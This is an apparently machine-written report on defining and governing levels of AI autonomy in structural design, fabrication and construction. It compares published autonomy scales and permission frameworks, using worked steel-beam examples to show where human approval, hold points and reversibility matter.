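# Levels of AI autonomy in structural design, fabrication and construction: how to define them and control movement between them

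## How structures are designed, checked and built, and where AI takes part

Structural engineers make sure that buildings and bridges can carry their loads. AI systems now propose floor framing, write input files for analysis software, compare drawings, and drive machines in factories and on building sites. An autonomy level is how far a firm, client or regulator has authorised such a system to carry out a particular task without a person deciding. It is separate from capability, which is what the system can technically do. Levels are set for each task, so one product may have a high level for tabulating loads and a low one for sizing columns.

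An illustrative working scale of AI autonomy, not an industry standard, runs from 0 to 5. Level 0 means no AI. At level 1 the AI advises. At level 2 it prepares work and a person checks every output. At level 3 it completes a bounded task and a person approves the result before release. At level 4 it releases its own work within set limits while people check samples and exceptions. At level 5 it works without set limits or routine checks.

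This section follows an ordinary four-storey steel-framed office building in the United States from the client's brief to handover, to show what an AI autonomy level would govern.

### From brief to handover

The structural engineer starts from the owner's brief and the architect's plans, which show the floor areas, their uses and where columns may stand. One licensed engineer, the engineer of record, takes professional responsibility for the structural design and in many places seals it. The engineer's team lists the loads (the building's own weight, people and furniture, wind, snow, earthquakes), with minimum values from the building code, and agrees with the architect on which way the beams span. The team then passes a layout to the next stage, with a short "basis of design" that states the loads, materials and codes.

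In the next step, analysis, an engineer models the frame as a set of points, the members that join them, the supports and the loads. A solver then computes forces, stresses and movements. It is deterministic software, so the same input always gives the same output. In the simplest case, it solves one set of equations, K u = F, where F lists the loads, K holds the stiffness of the frame (how much force it takes to move its points by a given amount) and u lists the unknown movements. It then uses u to calculate the force in every member. If the model includes a support that the real building lacks, the solver still returns precise forces, but they are wrong for the real building.

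After calculating the forces, the engineer picks member sizes and runs a code check, which compares the computed results with the limits in the building code. The result is usually a utilisation ratio, which is demand divided by capacity. Suppose a floor beam spans 8 m and carries a design load of 30 kN per metre, safety factors included. The largest bending moment is 30 × 8² / 8 = 240 kN·m. If the beam's capacity under the code is 300 kN·m, the ratio is 240 / 300 = 0.80, and the beam passes because the ratio is not above 1.0. Each beam has several such ratios, such as those for bending and shear, and the highest governs. The member sizes and calculations then go to the next stage together.

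Bolts, plates and welds must still join the beams to the columns, and here the American steel trade has a settled way of delegating. AISC's *Code of Standard Practice for Steel Buildings and Bridges* (2016), from the American Institute of Steel Construction, offers three options:

1. The designer draws every connection completely.
2. An experienced steel detailer, who turns the design into drawings of individual pieces, selects or completes connections from tables and loads that the designer supplies. The detailer does no engineering.
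3. A licensed engineer working for the fabricator designs the connections, and the designer, who knows the structure as a whole, reviews and approves them.

The code calls for one of these options for each connection, though a designer may group similar connections. The 2022 edition, which has since replaced this one, still allows delegation to the fabricator, as AISC's *Design Collaboration on Construction Projects* (2024) confirms.

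The engineer of record then issues structural drawings and a specification. On many projects, people who did not produce the design check it independently, ideally with their own model or hand calculations, and send back comments. The fabricator's connection engineer does not fill this role, since AISC states that this engineer is not providing a peer review of the contract documents. The drawings and calculations then go to the permit authority, normally the city or county building department, which reviews them against the code and issues the permit.

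The owner commits money and steel by releasing the structural documents for construction, because the fabricator and erector then rely on them. Under AISC's code, even a release for ordering material counts as release for construction. The detailer prepares shop drawings of each piece and erection drawings of the assembled frame, and the designer reviews them. AISC's *Model Review and Approval for Structural Steel* (2022) describes an alternative in which the designer reviews a digital model. The shop then cuts, drills and welds the steel. A fabricator who notices a discrepancy in the contract documents must report it promptly but has no duty to look for one. If the designer's office misses a mistake, there may be nobody later in the process whose job is to find it.

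On site, the general contractor coordinates the work, and the erector lifts and bolts the steel according to the erection drawings. Someone other than the builder usually does part of the inspection. Under a draft policy from HCAI (2024), the California agency that oversees hospital construction, the owner employs approved agencies to carry out special inspections and nondestructive tests, which examine welds without damaging them. The agencies' reports go into the project record.

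Some inspections take place at hold points, where work must stop until a named person releases it. Masterspec, a New Zealand publisher of building specifications, reserves hold points for critical work, including work that will be inaccessible for later inspection or correction. The standard example is reinforcement, which is inspected before the concrete is poured. Hutchies' *Hold and Witness Points*, an Australian builder's guide, also describes witness points, where the assigned party may come and inspect but work may continue whether or not they do. After the final inspection, the owner accepts the building and receives its records.

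### Where the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 fit

The research systems mostly do analysis. A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can give a plausible but wrong value for a bending moment. *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (2025) therefore has the model write code, which the agent (a language model with the means to run software) executes to get the answer. This has become normal practice. *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists eighteen earlier engineering systems, fourteen of which execute code or operate engineering software. One of the other four, a foundation-design system, had the language model produce the numbers itself.

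*Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent, which starts from a plain-language description of a frame's bays, storeys, supports, loads and section properties. One group of agents works out the coordinates of each point, which members join which points, and where the loads go, and compiles the results into one software-neutral file. A second group translates that file into input for ETABS, SAP2000 or OpenSees, three widely used analysis programs. In the two commercial programs, ETABS and SAP2000, the engineer imports the file, inspects the model on screen and then runs the program's solver. This is level 2 on the working scale, provided the engineer does inspect the model. The twenty test frames were more uniform than most real frames, since they all had fixed bases, linear elastic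 members and the same pattern of loading.

Jeon and colleagues automate a more specialised job, estimating the probability that a single structural component fails. Language-model agents formulate the problem, choose a method, write the code and interpret the result, and a person confirms key decisions. A separate program that contains no language model runs the code. If the run fails, the system reports the failure and gives no estimate. This arrangement prevents the language model from making up the calculation, but a wrong load or support can still enter at the start, and the program will process it as it would a correct one.

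Layout and early sizing tools are used one step earlier. Genia and TangoBuilder generate preliminary floor and wall framing in steel and wood, according to Sundal, Martin and colleagues (2025) in *Towards AI Adoption in the Structural Engineering Profession*. Asterisk, a tool from the engineering firm Thornton Tomasetti, uses geometry, wind and earthquake criteria, vibration limits and materials to produce member sizes, material quantities and embodied carbon, according to Dane and Naser (2025) in *Transforming Structural Engineering*. Dane works for the firm. Even so, Dane and Naser report that only a few firms were using AI-driven design optimisation in early design phases as of August 2025.

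Once drawings exist, AI tools can help review them. An engineer can upload a reinforcement schedule and a set of shop drawings and get a first cross-check, with a count of items and a summary table. Dane and Naser call this "nowhere near a complete review task" but value it as preparation for one. Sundal and colleagues report that some municipalities are starting to use CivCheck or Archistar for preliminary plan checking at permit intake. In a survey of architects' practices summarised by the law firm Beale & Co, 40% of AI users applied it to checking standards and regulations.

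Machines are used in the last stages, fabrication and construction. A fabrication robot makes a finished part by following cutting, drilling or welding instructions derived from the detailer's model, often with a camera or laser scan of the actual piece. A self-driving excavator moves earth using its position, its sensor readings and a digital model of the intended ground. An error in the file given to either machine carries through to the part it makes or the ground it shapes.

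### What practitioners report using

In daily practice, firms use AI for simpler tasks than those studied in research. The pilot projects that Sundal and colleagues collected from their own structural firms include searching company documents by chat, taking meeting notes, reviewing drawings and building models, detecting cracks in photographs, and writing scripts. One script reads shop drawings of steel joists into analysis software so that an engineer can check whether an existing roof can carry added load. None of the projects involves fabrication robots or site machines. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2025) likewise reports that infrastructure firms mainly use or try AI for document work and for productivity in design. AI commonly comes in software that engineers already own, according to *Structural Engineering Report Explores the Future of AI Adoption, Workforce, and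 Teams* from the US National Council of Structural Engineers Associations (NCSEA).

Reported use of these tools varies widely depending on who is surveyed. In *Architects and engineers relying daily on AI to design cities and infrastructure*, a global survey commissioned by the engineering consultancy Arup, 36% of engineers, architects and city planners said they rely on AI daily, and more than 80% said they use it at least weekly. In NCSEA's *A Transformative Era*, almost 30% of respondents used it weekly or daily. The samples differ too much for a direct comparison.

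The largest recent survey of AI use in construction is the *AI in commercial property and construction report 2026* (Storey, Sawhney and Pitman, 2026), for the surveyors' body RICS. Of its 1,883 construction respondents, 39% reported early pilots, 19% regular use in specific processes (up from 12% a year earlier) and about 4% widespread or full use. The survey measured how widely organisations use AI, not how much it decides alone, so a firm that uses AI to transcribe meetings and one that uses it to size beams could fall into the same category.

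Rules for using AI lag behind its use. Only about 26% of respondents told NCSEA that their organisation had a formal AI policy. *Digital reflections* (Lockhart, 2026) reports that members of the UK's Institution of Structural Engineers are adopting digital tools quickly but often lack structured guidance. These descriptions suggest that most design tools now in use are at level 1 or level 2. Adoption figures cannot show whether the checking that level 2 assumes actually happens.

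### Why an error here is unlike a software error

Suppose an agent reads the design load on the 8 m beam as 20 kN per metre instead of 30. The solver then returns a moment of 160 kN·m instead of 240. The engineer picks a lighter beam with a capacity of 200 kN·m, and the utilisation ratio is 0.80, as before. The true ratio is 240 / 200 = 1.20. The code check does not catch the error because it tests whether the model meets the code, not whether the model matches the building.

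The fault does not show in the finished floor either, because design loads are deliberately set at levels that rarely occur. On a normal working day the beam might carry 15 kN per metre, which produces a bending moment of 120 kN·m, or 60% of the lighter beam's capacity. People could work on that floor for years before a crowded event or a change of use overloads the beam. A web service with a comparable fault would probably fail visibly within days, and its makers would restore the previous version. Builders cannot do the same with concrete. Once it has set with reinforcement missing, somebody has to find the gap by scanning or drilling, then break out or strengthen a part of the building that other parts already rest on.

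Slow feedback also weakens learning. Prevatt (2026), in *AI Use in Structural Engineering Practice, and the Preservation of Engineering Judgment*, argues that a profession organised around separate, quickly completed tasks gets worse at recognising failures that build up slowly. In his example, which predates AI, research after the 1970 tornado in Lubbock, Texas, identified practical ways to strengthen low-rise houses, but model building codes have not systematically adopted them, and similar damage recurs. The essay does not measure this effect, but it bears on any plan to judge an AI system by its record, because a year without a collapse is very weak evidence that the year's designs are sound.

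One tool can also repeat the same mistake on every project that uses it. In *Implementing AI in structural engineering*, the Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE) therefore tells firms to have a way to shut down unsafe AI tools and to track the projects where related errors may have gone unnoticed. The tracking is needed because shutting down a tool does not correct errors in existing buildings.

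### What a level has to specify

The three connection options in the steel code already do part of the job of an autonomy level. They fix what the detailer may decide, from what information, and who approves the result. But they lean on a person's record: the code wants an experienced detailer for one kind of work and a licensed engineer for another. An AI system has no licence and no career behind it, so somebody has to write down what the steel trade can take for granted. For each task, that comes to five things:

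- Permitted actions: whether the system may only propose a beam size, or may also alter the model and issue the drawing, and for which spans, materials, loads and codes.
- Supervision: who looks at the work, what they compare it with, and at which hold points it waits for them.
- Evidence: what results, on what kinds of structure, justify this level and not the one below.
- Fallback: what the system and the people around it do when it fails, cannot finish, or meets a structure outside its limits.
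- Approval: which named person or body may grant the level, raise it or take it away.

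## Existing scales of autonomy and what they measure

Researchers and standards bodies have published scales of automation since 1978, and a firm that has to write down those five things can borrow from them. Nearly all the scales run from a person doing everything to a machine doing everything, but they rank different things, so they are not interchangeable.

### Scales from outside construction

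The oldest comes from work under the sea. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how an operator and a computer can share the remote control of submersible vehicles and their manipulators. Their ten levels rank how much say the person keeps over a single decision. In the form that later researchers usually cite, they are:

1. The computer gives no help.
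2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It carries out its recommendation unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
7. It acts, then tells the person.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if the person asks.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if its own rules call for that.
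10. It acts and ignores the person.

For a structural office, the important step is from level 5 to level 6. Suppose the engineer is on leave when the system proposes a beam. At level 5, the system does not add the beam to the drawing until the engineer approves it, much like a hold point on site. At level 6, it adds the beam once the time allowed for a veto runs out.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) keeps the range from manual to automatic but applies it separately to four stages of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, when an agent reads the design load from the project documents, runs the solver and recommends a beam, the first two stages are almost fully automatic, while the engineer still makes the choice. If the agent misreads the load in the first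 stage, an engineer who reviews only the recommendation sees nothing odd. Scoring each stage separately shows where the engineer needs to check, which a single score would not do.

The model is based on a simple account of how people process information, from perceiving to acting. Parasuraman and colleagues meant designers to choose the degree of automation mainly by its effect on people: their workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. They put the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision second, which looks wrong, or at least incomplete, for a building.

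The best-known scale is for road vehicles. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, has six levels. According to *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025), the levels differ in who drives, whether the system works only in limited conditions, and who takes over when it cannot continue.

- Level 0, no driving automation: the person drives.
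- Level 1, driver assistance: the system helps with steering or with speed.
- Level 2, partial automation: it handles both, and the driver watches the road.
- Level 3, conditional automation: it does all the driving in limited conditions, and a person takes over when it prompts them.
- Level 4, high automation: it also handles its own fallback.
- Level 5, full automation: it drives in any conditions.

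The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives traffic jam assist as an example of level 2. The car steers and keeps its distance in a motorway queue, but the driver must be ready to take control at any time.

A committee agreed these definitions rather than deriving them from experiments, and readers have had trouble with them. Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation* reports a revision that clarified misinterpreted concepts, including the difference between levels 3 and 4. *Automated driving*, SAE's summary of the standard, describes the levels as technical, not legal, and notes that one car can operate at different levels depending on which feature is switched on. The standard also includes a feature's limits in its description. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains that the "operational design domain" is when and where designers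 intend a feature to work. Structural design needs an equivalent, called the operating envelope.

J3016's treatment of failure transfers less well to structural design. At level 3, a driver takes over when the car prompts them, but an agent that misread a load would send no prompt, because the solver would still run and the code check would still pass.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks the autonomy of software agents by the role left to the user.

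| Level | User's role | What the user does | Control the user must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for parts of it | The agent acts only on the user's call or approval |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, and can edit its work | Either side can hand over control, and both see the progress |
| 3 | Consultant | Answers the agent's questions and requests changes | A way to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no |
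| 4 | Approver | Clears blockages and signs off consequential actions | Approval requests, on conditions the user can set |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log | An emergency off switch |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. A very capable agent may run at level 1, which they recommend for high-stakes work that needs a lot of expertise. They see level 4 as suited to jobs with many small, low-stakes decisions. Structural design involves plenty of both kinds of work, often within the same day.

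"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" bases its five levels on argument, following one imaginary agent through all of them. It also sketches a test but does not report running it. An agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses a required success rate, a user gives approvals, then advice, then closer help, until it succeeds. Its level is set by the least help it needs. This conflicts with the paper's main claim, that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. An agent that can size beams unaided would score 5 on skill, but if it were set to wait for approval, it would stall in the first round and score lower. The result mixes skill with settings, and a firm deciding what to authorise needs to know about each.

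### Scales made for design work

Altavilla and Blanco (2020), in *Are AI Tools Going to Be the New Designers?*, found no such scale in research on design, so they built one from the literature on automation and an existing model of how designers work. The model has four activities: generating a design, evaluating it, modifying it and selecting the final version. They give each activity its own level from 1 to 5, based on who sets the objectives ("direction") and who does the work ("execution").

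At level 1 the designer both directs and executes the work. At level 2 the designer directs and does most of the work, with some support from the tool. At level 3 the designer directs and the tool executes. Level 4 reverses these roles, with the designer working within limits set by the tool. At level 5 the tool both directs and executes.

Altavilla and Blanco tried the grid on two published tools. One designs windows for buildings based on customers' reactions. They scored it 3 for evaluation, 3 for modification, 2 for generation because the designer supplies the starting designs, and 5 for selection because the software chooses the final one. They suggest that users could also give a tool one overall value. The window tool's average would be 3.25, which looks moderate even though the tool makes the final choice by itself. The other tool, which extracts lists of requirements from documents,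 scored 3 for generation, 2 for evaluation, 1 for modification and 1 for selection. Altavilla and Blanco state that two examples do not validate the grid and that they have yet to apply it in industry.

It is hard to see why level 4, where a person designs within a tool's limits, should rank above a level where a tool designs within a person's limits. Altavilla and Blanco also summarise the tool as working independently from level 4 upwards, which does not match the grid. Still, level 4 covers something that the general scales miss. If software fixes the maximum depth of every floor beam, it has made a large part of the decision before the engineer opens the catalogue of sections.

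*Evolving Architectural Paradigms* (Rafizadeh, Belek Fialho Teixeira et al., CAADRIA 2024) presents a scale for architecture. For design and documentation, level 1 is manual work and level 2 is computer drafting. Level 3 is parametric modelling, in which changing one dimension updates the rest of the model. Level 4 is simulation and optimisation. At level 5, generative AI produces designs from a request in ordinary language. Fabrication and construction have a separate list of six levels, which ends with robots that build on their own.

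Rafizadeh and colleagues say that their levels rank how much human input the machine needs, but they describe each level as a kind of software. A script that searches the catalogue for the lightest adequate beam is level 4, and a language model that takes the same request in words is level 5. These levels would stay the same even if the firm released the script's beams without anyone looking at them and had an engineer recalculate every beam the language model chose. Rafizadeh and colleagues call theirs an opinion paper and leave validation to later work.

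### One floor beam on three scales

The 8 m beam shows how much the scales differ. In one arrangement, the engineer supplies the layout, the loads, the steel grade and a rule to use the lightest section with a utilisation ratio no higher than 1.0. An agent runs the solver and the code check, proposes one section, and enters it in the model once the engineer approves. In the other, a tool works out a carbon budget and a maximum depth for the floor and narrows the catalogue to six sections. The engineer then does the calculations and chooses one.

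None of the published scales mentions floor beams, so the placings below are a matter of judgement.

| Scale | Agent sizes the beam, engineer approves | Tool sets the limits, engineer sizes the beam |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, 1 to 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Feng and colleagues, 1 to 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Altavilla and Blanco, 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 |

The second arrangement has less autonomy than the first on Sheridan and Verplank's scale and on Feng and colleagues', which depend on who acts and who approves, but more on Altavilla and Blanco's, which depends on who sets the objectives. Because the scales rank the two arrangements in opposite orders, no conversion table could reconcile them.

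Even where the scales rank agents in the same order, they give different impressions of how autonomous an agent is. The agent that waits for approval is in the middle of Sheridan and Verplank's scale but one step from the top of Feng and colleagues'. None of the placings would change if the beam were a 40 m girder over a railway station. Of the general scales, only J3016 includes operating conditions in its levels.

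### The case against a single ladder

Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* quotes a 2013 report for the US aviation regulator on how pilots use automated flight systems. Several airlines had written policies that ranked cockpit automation in a simple hierarchy. But pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the other systems on and off in different combinations. The airlines concluded that the hierarchy did not exist and went back to letting pilots choose the right combination for the situation. Ranking a design agent's autonomy on a single scale raises the same problem, because reading the loads, running the analysis, checking the code and producing the drawing can each be automatic or manual.

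A weaker example comes from the oil industry. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker whose technical group had spent five or six meetings on levels of automation asked whether anyone there found them useful, and nobody said yes. This was a single workshop, but the attendees designed such systems for a living.

AI researchers have also begun to separate autonomy from an agent's other properties. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) treats autonomy as one of five dimensions of an agent. Another is its ability to stay consistent over a long job. A structural agent that needs very little supervision could score high on autonomy and still be inconsistent, using one steel grade on the second floor and another on the fourth.

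A numbered scale also encourages people to aim for higher levels. Rafizadeh and colleagues write that moving up their levels saves time and improves design outcomes, but they report no measurements of either and later in the paper warn of formulaic designs. Feng and colleagues reject the idea that more autonomy makes an agent better.

The Defense Science Board (2012), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, objected that levels focus attention on the machine rather than the work that people and machines do together. It proposed a three-facet framework instead. According to *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), the first facet is the "cognitive echelon", or scope of control. In a design office, that would mean describing separately what the junior engineer, the engineer of record and the client each hand over to the system, which a single level for "the AI" leaves out. Jamieson and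 Skraaning found a similar gap when they worked on highly automated nuclear plants. Research on levels gave them no useful guidance on whether one operator or the whole crew should deal with the automated agents.

Experiments on complex work give little support to the idea that the level of automation predicts people's performance, perceived workload and awareness of the situation. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, had hoped it would. In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 studies and did find such patterns, but Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 used participants who were not students. They added their own experiment to those four, unpublished at the time, which tested licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. More automation went with better routine performance in one of the five studies, worse performance in another,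 and no clear difference in the other three. In the nuclear experiment, awareness of the situation rose with automation, contrary to the usual worry that it falls.

The comparison covers only five studies, and Jamieson and Skraaning have doubts about the ranking method they borrowed for it. Their evidence also concerns levels as predictions, whereas an autonomy level in this report is a permission, which can be clear without predicting anyone's workload. The weakness of levels as predictions still matters wherever a level relies on a person's check, because naming the checker does not establish that the check will work.

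### Why regulators and contracts still want a label

The researcher David Kaber has defended levels against this criticism. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he concedes that the evidence is inconsistent but considers levels useful, and the best his field can offer designers until someone produces a replacement. He points to SAE's adoption of a scale as a sign that levels are useful. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a model that predicts badly is not useful, and that the lack of an alternative is no reason to keep it.

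That answer is convincing for someone laying out a control room but less so for someone drafting a contract, because a client, a designer and an insurer need a term that all three will read the same way, and they cannot renegotiate a page of conditions for every beam. Cihon and colleagues similarly argue that measuring autonomy helps organisations allocate accountability and clarify who is liable. The steel trade's three connection options already provide such terms. A designer can write "option 3" on a drawing, and the code defines the duties that follow. Feng and colleagues propose a comparable system for software, in which an outside body would certify the highest level at which a particular agent may run in a particular environment.

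A level number is ambiguous unless the scale is named. "Level 4" can mean that the computer recommends one option (Sheridan and Verplank), that the car handles its own fallback (J3016), that the user only approves (Feng and colleagues), or that the tool sets the limits and the person does the work (Altavilla and Blanco). The working scale used here adds a fifth meaning. A contract that specifies "level 4 autonomy" without naming the scale could be read in any of these ways, and that ambiguity could be expensive.

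Users of a label must also be able to apply it consistently, and hardly anybody has tested that. In a small test, Cihon and colleagues scored software agents separately for impact (what the agent can do, and where) and oversight (how people direct and monitor it). Three researchers read the source code of ten applications and rated five attributes as lower, middle or higher. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.64 overall, 0.65 for how far a person stays involved, 0.47 for how easily users can see what the system is doing, and only 0.30 for what actions the system can take.

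The last figure is concerning because permitted actions are the first thing that a level for structural work has to specify. The raters had to infer the actions from code, where developers can add their own tools. A firm that writes down the permitted actions should do better, though nobody has shown that it would. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that seeks approval only after trying several tools is more autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click. Their ratings could not settle this, and the answer depends on what the person is approving.

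### Full autonomy as the wrong aim

People also disagree about whether the top level, full autonomy, should be the goal. In *Could AI design a bridge?*, a post on the blog of the UK's Institution of Civil Engineers, Rustell (2025) writes that many people see full autonomy as inevitable but that he does not think it is "where we should be aiming". This is his own view, not the institution's policy. He lectures in structural engineering at Brunel University and founded an AI company, so he is unlikely to be hostile to the technology.

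He argues partly from how design time is spent, putting analysis and calculation at about 15% of the design process, searching for information at 20%, writing reports at 25% and administration at 10%. He gives no source for these shares, but if they are roughly right, an agent that did all the analysis and calculation on its own would save less time than one that did all the searching for information.

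Rustell also argues that linking several difficult problems produces a fragile and opaque system. If four linked steps are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all four are right only about 81% of the time, which supports his point about fragility. He raises liability too, since clients will pay more for a human partly because there is somebody to blame when things go wrong. He expects legal, regulatory and public objections to outweigh the technical ones, so better models alone would not resolve his concerns.

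As an alternative, Rustell imagines an assistant that collects soil data from emails, compares it with the design codes, updates the analysis model, tests three foundation options and drafts a memo. This is also a chain of linked problems, but the assistant must list its assumptions and sources at every step so that an engineer can follow the chain and interrupt it. Rustell expects AI to take on more complex tasks as confidence grows, but he objects to treating autonomy as the goal. His objection applies to any scale whose users assume that a task at level 2 must eventually move up, when some tasks can stay there permanently.

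### What a usable scale has to keep

Sheridan and Verplank's levels 5 to 7 specify what happens when the engineer doesn't respond, and a scale for structural work needs to be equally clear. The working scale makes this distinction between levels 3 and 4. At level 3 a beam waits until the engineer approves it, while at level 4 it can go to the fabricator without approval. The scale has no separate level for a timed veto, where the beam goes ahead unless the engineer objects within a set time. A firm that wants to use one should count it as level 4, because the beam can reach the fabricator before anybody has looked at it.

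The four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues are a good reason to divide tasks into small steps. "Sizing a beam" should become reading the loads, running the analysis, choosing the section and entering it in the model, each with its own level. The scale should also follow J3016 in stating the operating conditions and the fallback alongside the level. For a beam, the conditions would cover spans, loads, materials and codes, and the fallback would have to allow for errors that the system does not flag.

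The scale should also include the controls that Feng and colleagues list, because an engineer who can only approve or reject has less control than one who can edit the model. It should also record who set the objectives, a question Altavilla and Blanco raise. Otherwise, a tool could fix the depth of every floor beam and still count as an adviser. Rafizadeh and colleagues are right to keep separate lists for design and physical work, but the definitions should not depend on the type of software.

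A firm can easily copy Cihon and colleagues' trial by describing ten arrangements on paper, having several engineers independently assign a level to each, and comparing the answers. Where the engineers disagree, the definition needs rewriting before anyone puts it in a contract.

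## Setting what an AI system may do at each level

Design offices already separate what people are able to do from what they are allowed to do. A graduate who sizes beams correctly still needs a senior engineer's approval before the drawing goes out. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong et al., 2026) applies the same separation to AI agents. Its framework extends a risk process that ExxonMobil, where all six authors work, has run for two years.

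### Capability as a ceiling

The framework gives every agent two ratings, one from C1 to C5 for what it can technically do and one from A1 to A5 for what the company allows it to do.

| | Capability (C) | Allowed autonomy (A) | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises patterns or returns a result on request | Carries out one local task when a person calls it | Do the work and correct errors directly |
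| 2 | Reasons well enough to help with a decision | Recommends only | Decide, and carry out every action |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to complete a task that a person defines | Carries out a workflow of several steps | Supervise, and approve actions or keep the means to undo them |
| 4 | Works out and completes an open-ended workflow from a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed constraints, including by irreversible actions | Set goals and constraints in advance and handle exceptions |
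| 5 | Runs a whole operation, monitors it and adapts | Makes and carries out decisions within authorised policies | Set the policies |

To place an agent, a reviewer works downwards:

1. Assess the capability of the whole system. Agents that can each complete only a defined task may pursue an open-ended goal once someone links them together.
2. Treat the result as a ceiling. A C4 system can receive A4 at most.
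3. Ask whether the risk is acceptable at that level, given the possible harm, whether people can reverse the actions, who is accountable and what would limit the damage.
4. If it is not, lower the allowed level and ask again.
5. If the risk is still unacceptable at A1, do not deploy the system. Redesign it.

ExxonMobil has used this on a deployed system unrelated to structures, which finds and repairs gaps in drilling sensor data. When a request comes in, a supervising agent calls on other agents to locate the gap, diagnose the cause and start a job that fills in the missing data. Each of these agents is C3 and the combination is C4. The company runs the system at A3, with a person approving consequential actions, because a badly judged repair can corrupt the systems that use the data. Zheng and colleagues consider even A3 justified only because people can check the results against the true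 data, the chains of reasoning are short and the repairs are reversible.

Their other example is closer to structural work. It is an AI system that advises oil-field engineers, who review about 20,000 field reports a year, and among other things it sizes equipment for wells. It could technically run at A3, but the company keeps it at A2, where it only recommends, partly because nobody can undo a wrong size once the equipment is down the well. A beam is similarly hard to replace under a finished floor, although an engineer can recalculate it independently before anyone installs it.

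Zheng and colleagues report no error rates for either system and no comparison with another way of setting levels. The examples show that a large company can apply the procedure, but not that it leads to the right level.

The ceiling is also awkward for engineering because the C ratings measure how well an agent plans and uses tools, but reflect little of how often it is right. An agent that plans a whole floor but misreads one load in fifty could still rate C4. A simple script that searches a catalogue for the lightest adequate beam would probably rate C1, which limits it to A1, although it may well be safer to leave running than the agent. A structural firm could keep the ceiling but would have to add a measure of accuracy on the task itself.

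### Risk, and whether anyone can undo the action

Step 3 matters most, and Zheng and colleagues leave it to whatever risk questionnaire a company already has. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) could fill this gap. It scores an agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions, including how many people an error could affect and whether anyone can reverse it. A single score of 3 puts the agent in the high-risk tier. An agent that scores 1 on eleven dimensions and 3 on reversibility is therefore high-risk, whereas averaging its scores would give 14 / 12, or about 1.17, and hide the irreversible action.

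That suits structures, where one bad property can outweigh many good ones. It is also blunt, because an agent that may release drawings for construction would be high-risk whether the building is a garden store or a stadium. The tier leads to a set of controls, such as third-party validation, but does not translate directly into a level of autonomy.

Reversibility needs separate treatment because approval does not supply it. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, who study regulated settings such as public administration, distinguish who authorises an action from whether anyone can undo it. Authorisation is part of how a firm arranges the work, while reversibility depends on the action and on what it costs to reverse in practice. They rank an agent's reach in five steps:

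1. It works only from the text that someone supplies.
2. It uses safe local tools, such as a sandboxed calculation.
3. It reads outside sources but cannot change them.
4. It makes changes that are cheap to undo, such as drafts.
5. It makes changes that are costly to undo, such as final submissions or payments.

An agent that can only read data can run unattended with modest risk, and an agent with powerful tools may be acceptable if a person triggers every step. But if the engineer of record approves a wrong beam in a hurry, the fabricator will order the wrong steel, just as it would if the agent had released the design without approval.

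Safin and Balta's remedy is "write staging", in which the agent writes to a draft and a separate step turns the draft into the official record. In a structural office, the agent would put its beam sizes in a working copy, and the engineer would merge them into the project model. Until the merge, anyone can delete a mistake from the working copy.

One of Safin and Balta's worked examples shows a limit of the comparison with structures. In it, an agent sorts incoming documents for a public body and emails them to the responsible unit. They class the email as reversible, partly because the person who receives a misdirected document can correct the error. They did not add a staging layer, and the designers dropped the compulsory human review once accuracy had improved. A steel fabricator is a much weaker safeguard than that recipient, because the fabricator has no duty to look for errors and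 a beam that is merely too light may not look like one.

Structural decisions also become harder to undo as a project proceeds. Changing a beam takes minutes in the working model. After the mill order, it may mean buying steel twice, and once the slab is in place, it means strengthening the installed beam. An edit that is reversible early in the project can therefore be practically irreversible a few months later, so a permission has to state the project stage at which it ends.

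### Consequence classes as a cap

Structural engineers can already grade buildings by the consequences of failure. The first generation of EN 1990, the European standard on the basis of structural design, uses three consequence classes, CC1 (low), CC2 (medium) and CC3 (high). Infosteel's *Steel Buildings in Europe* explains that a companion standard on accidental loads splits CC2 into a lower and an upper risk group. The upper group includes blocks of flats with 5 to 15 storeys.

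The second generation adds CC0 below these classes and CC4 above them, according to *The Second Generation Eurocodes* by Formichi (2025), who chairs the committee responsible for the standard. Designers may use provisions other than the Eurocodes for CC0.

The class can change the calculation itself. Denmark's national rules, in Bygningsreglementet's *DS/EN 1990 DK NA:2024* (2024), apply a load factor of 1.1 in CC3 and 1.0 in CC2 and CC1. If the 1.1 factor applied to the whole load on the 8 m beam, the bending moment would rise from 240 to 264 kN·m and the utilisation ratio from 0.80 to 0.88.

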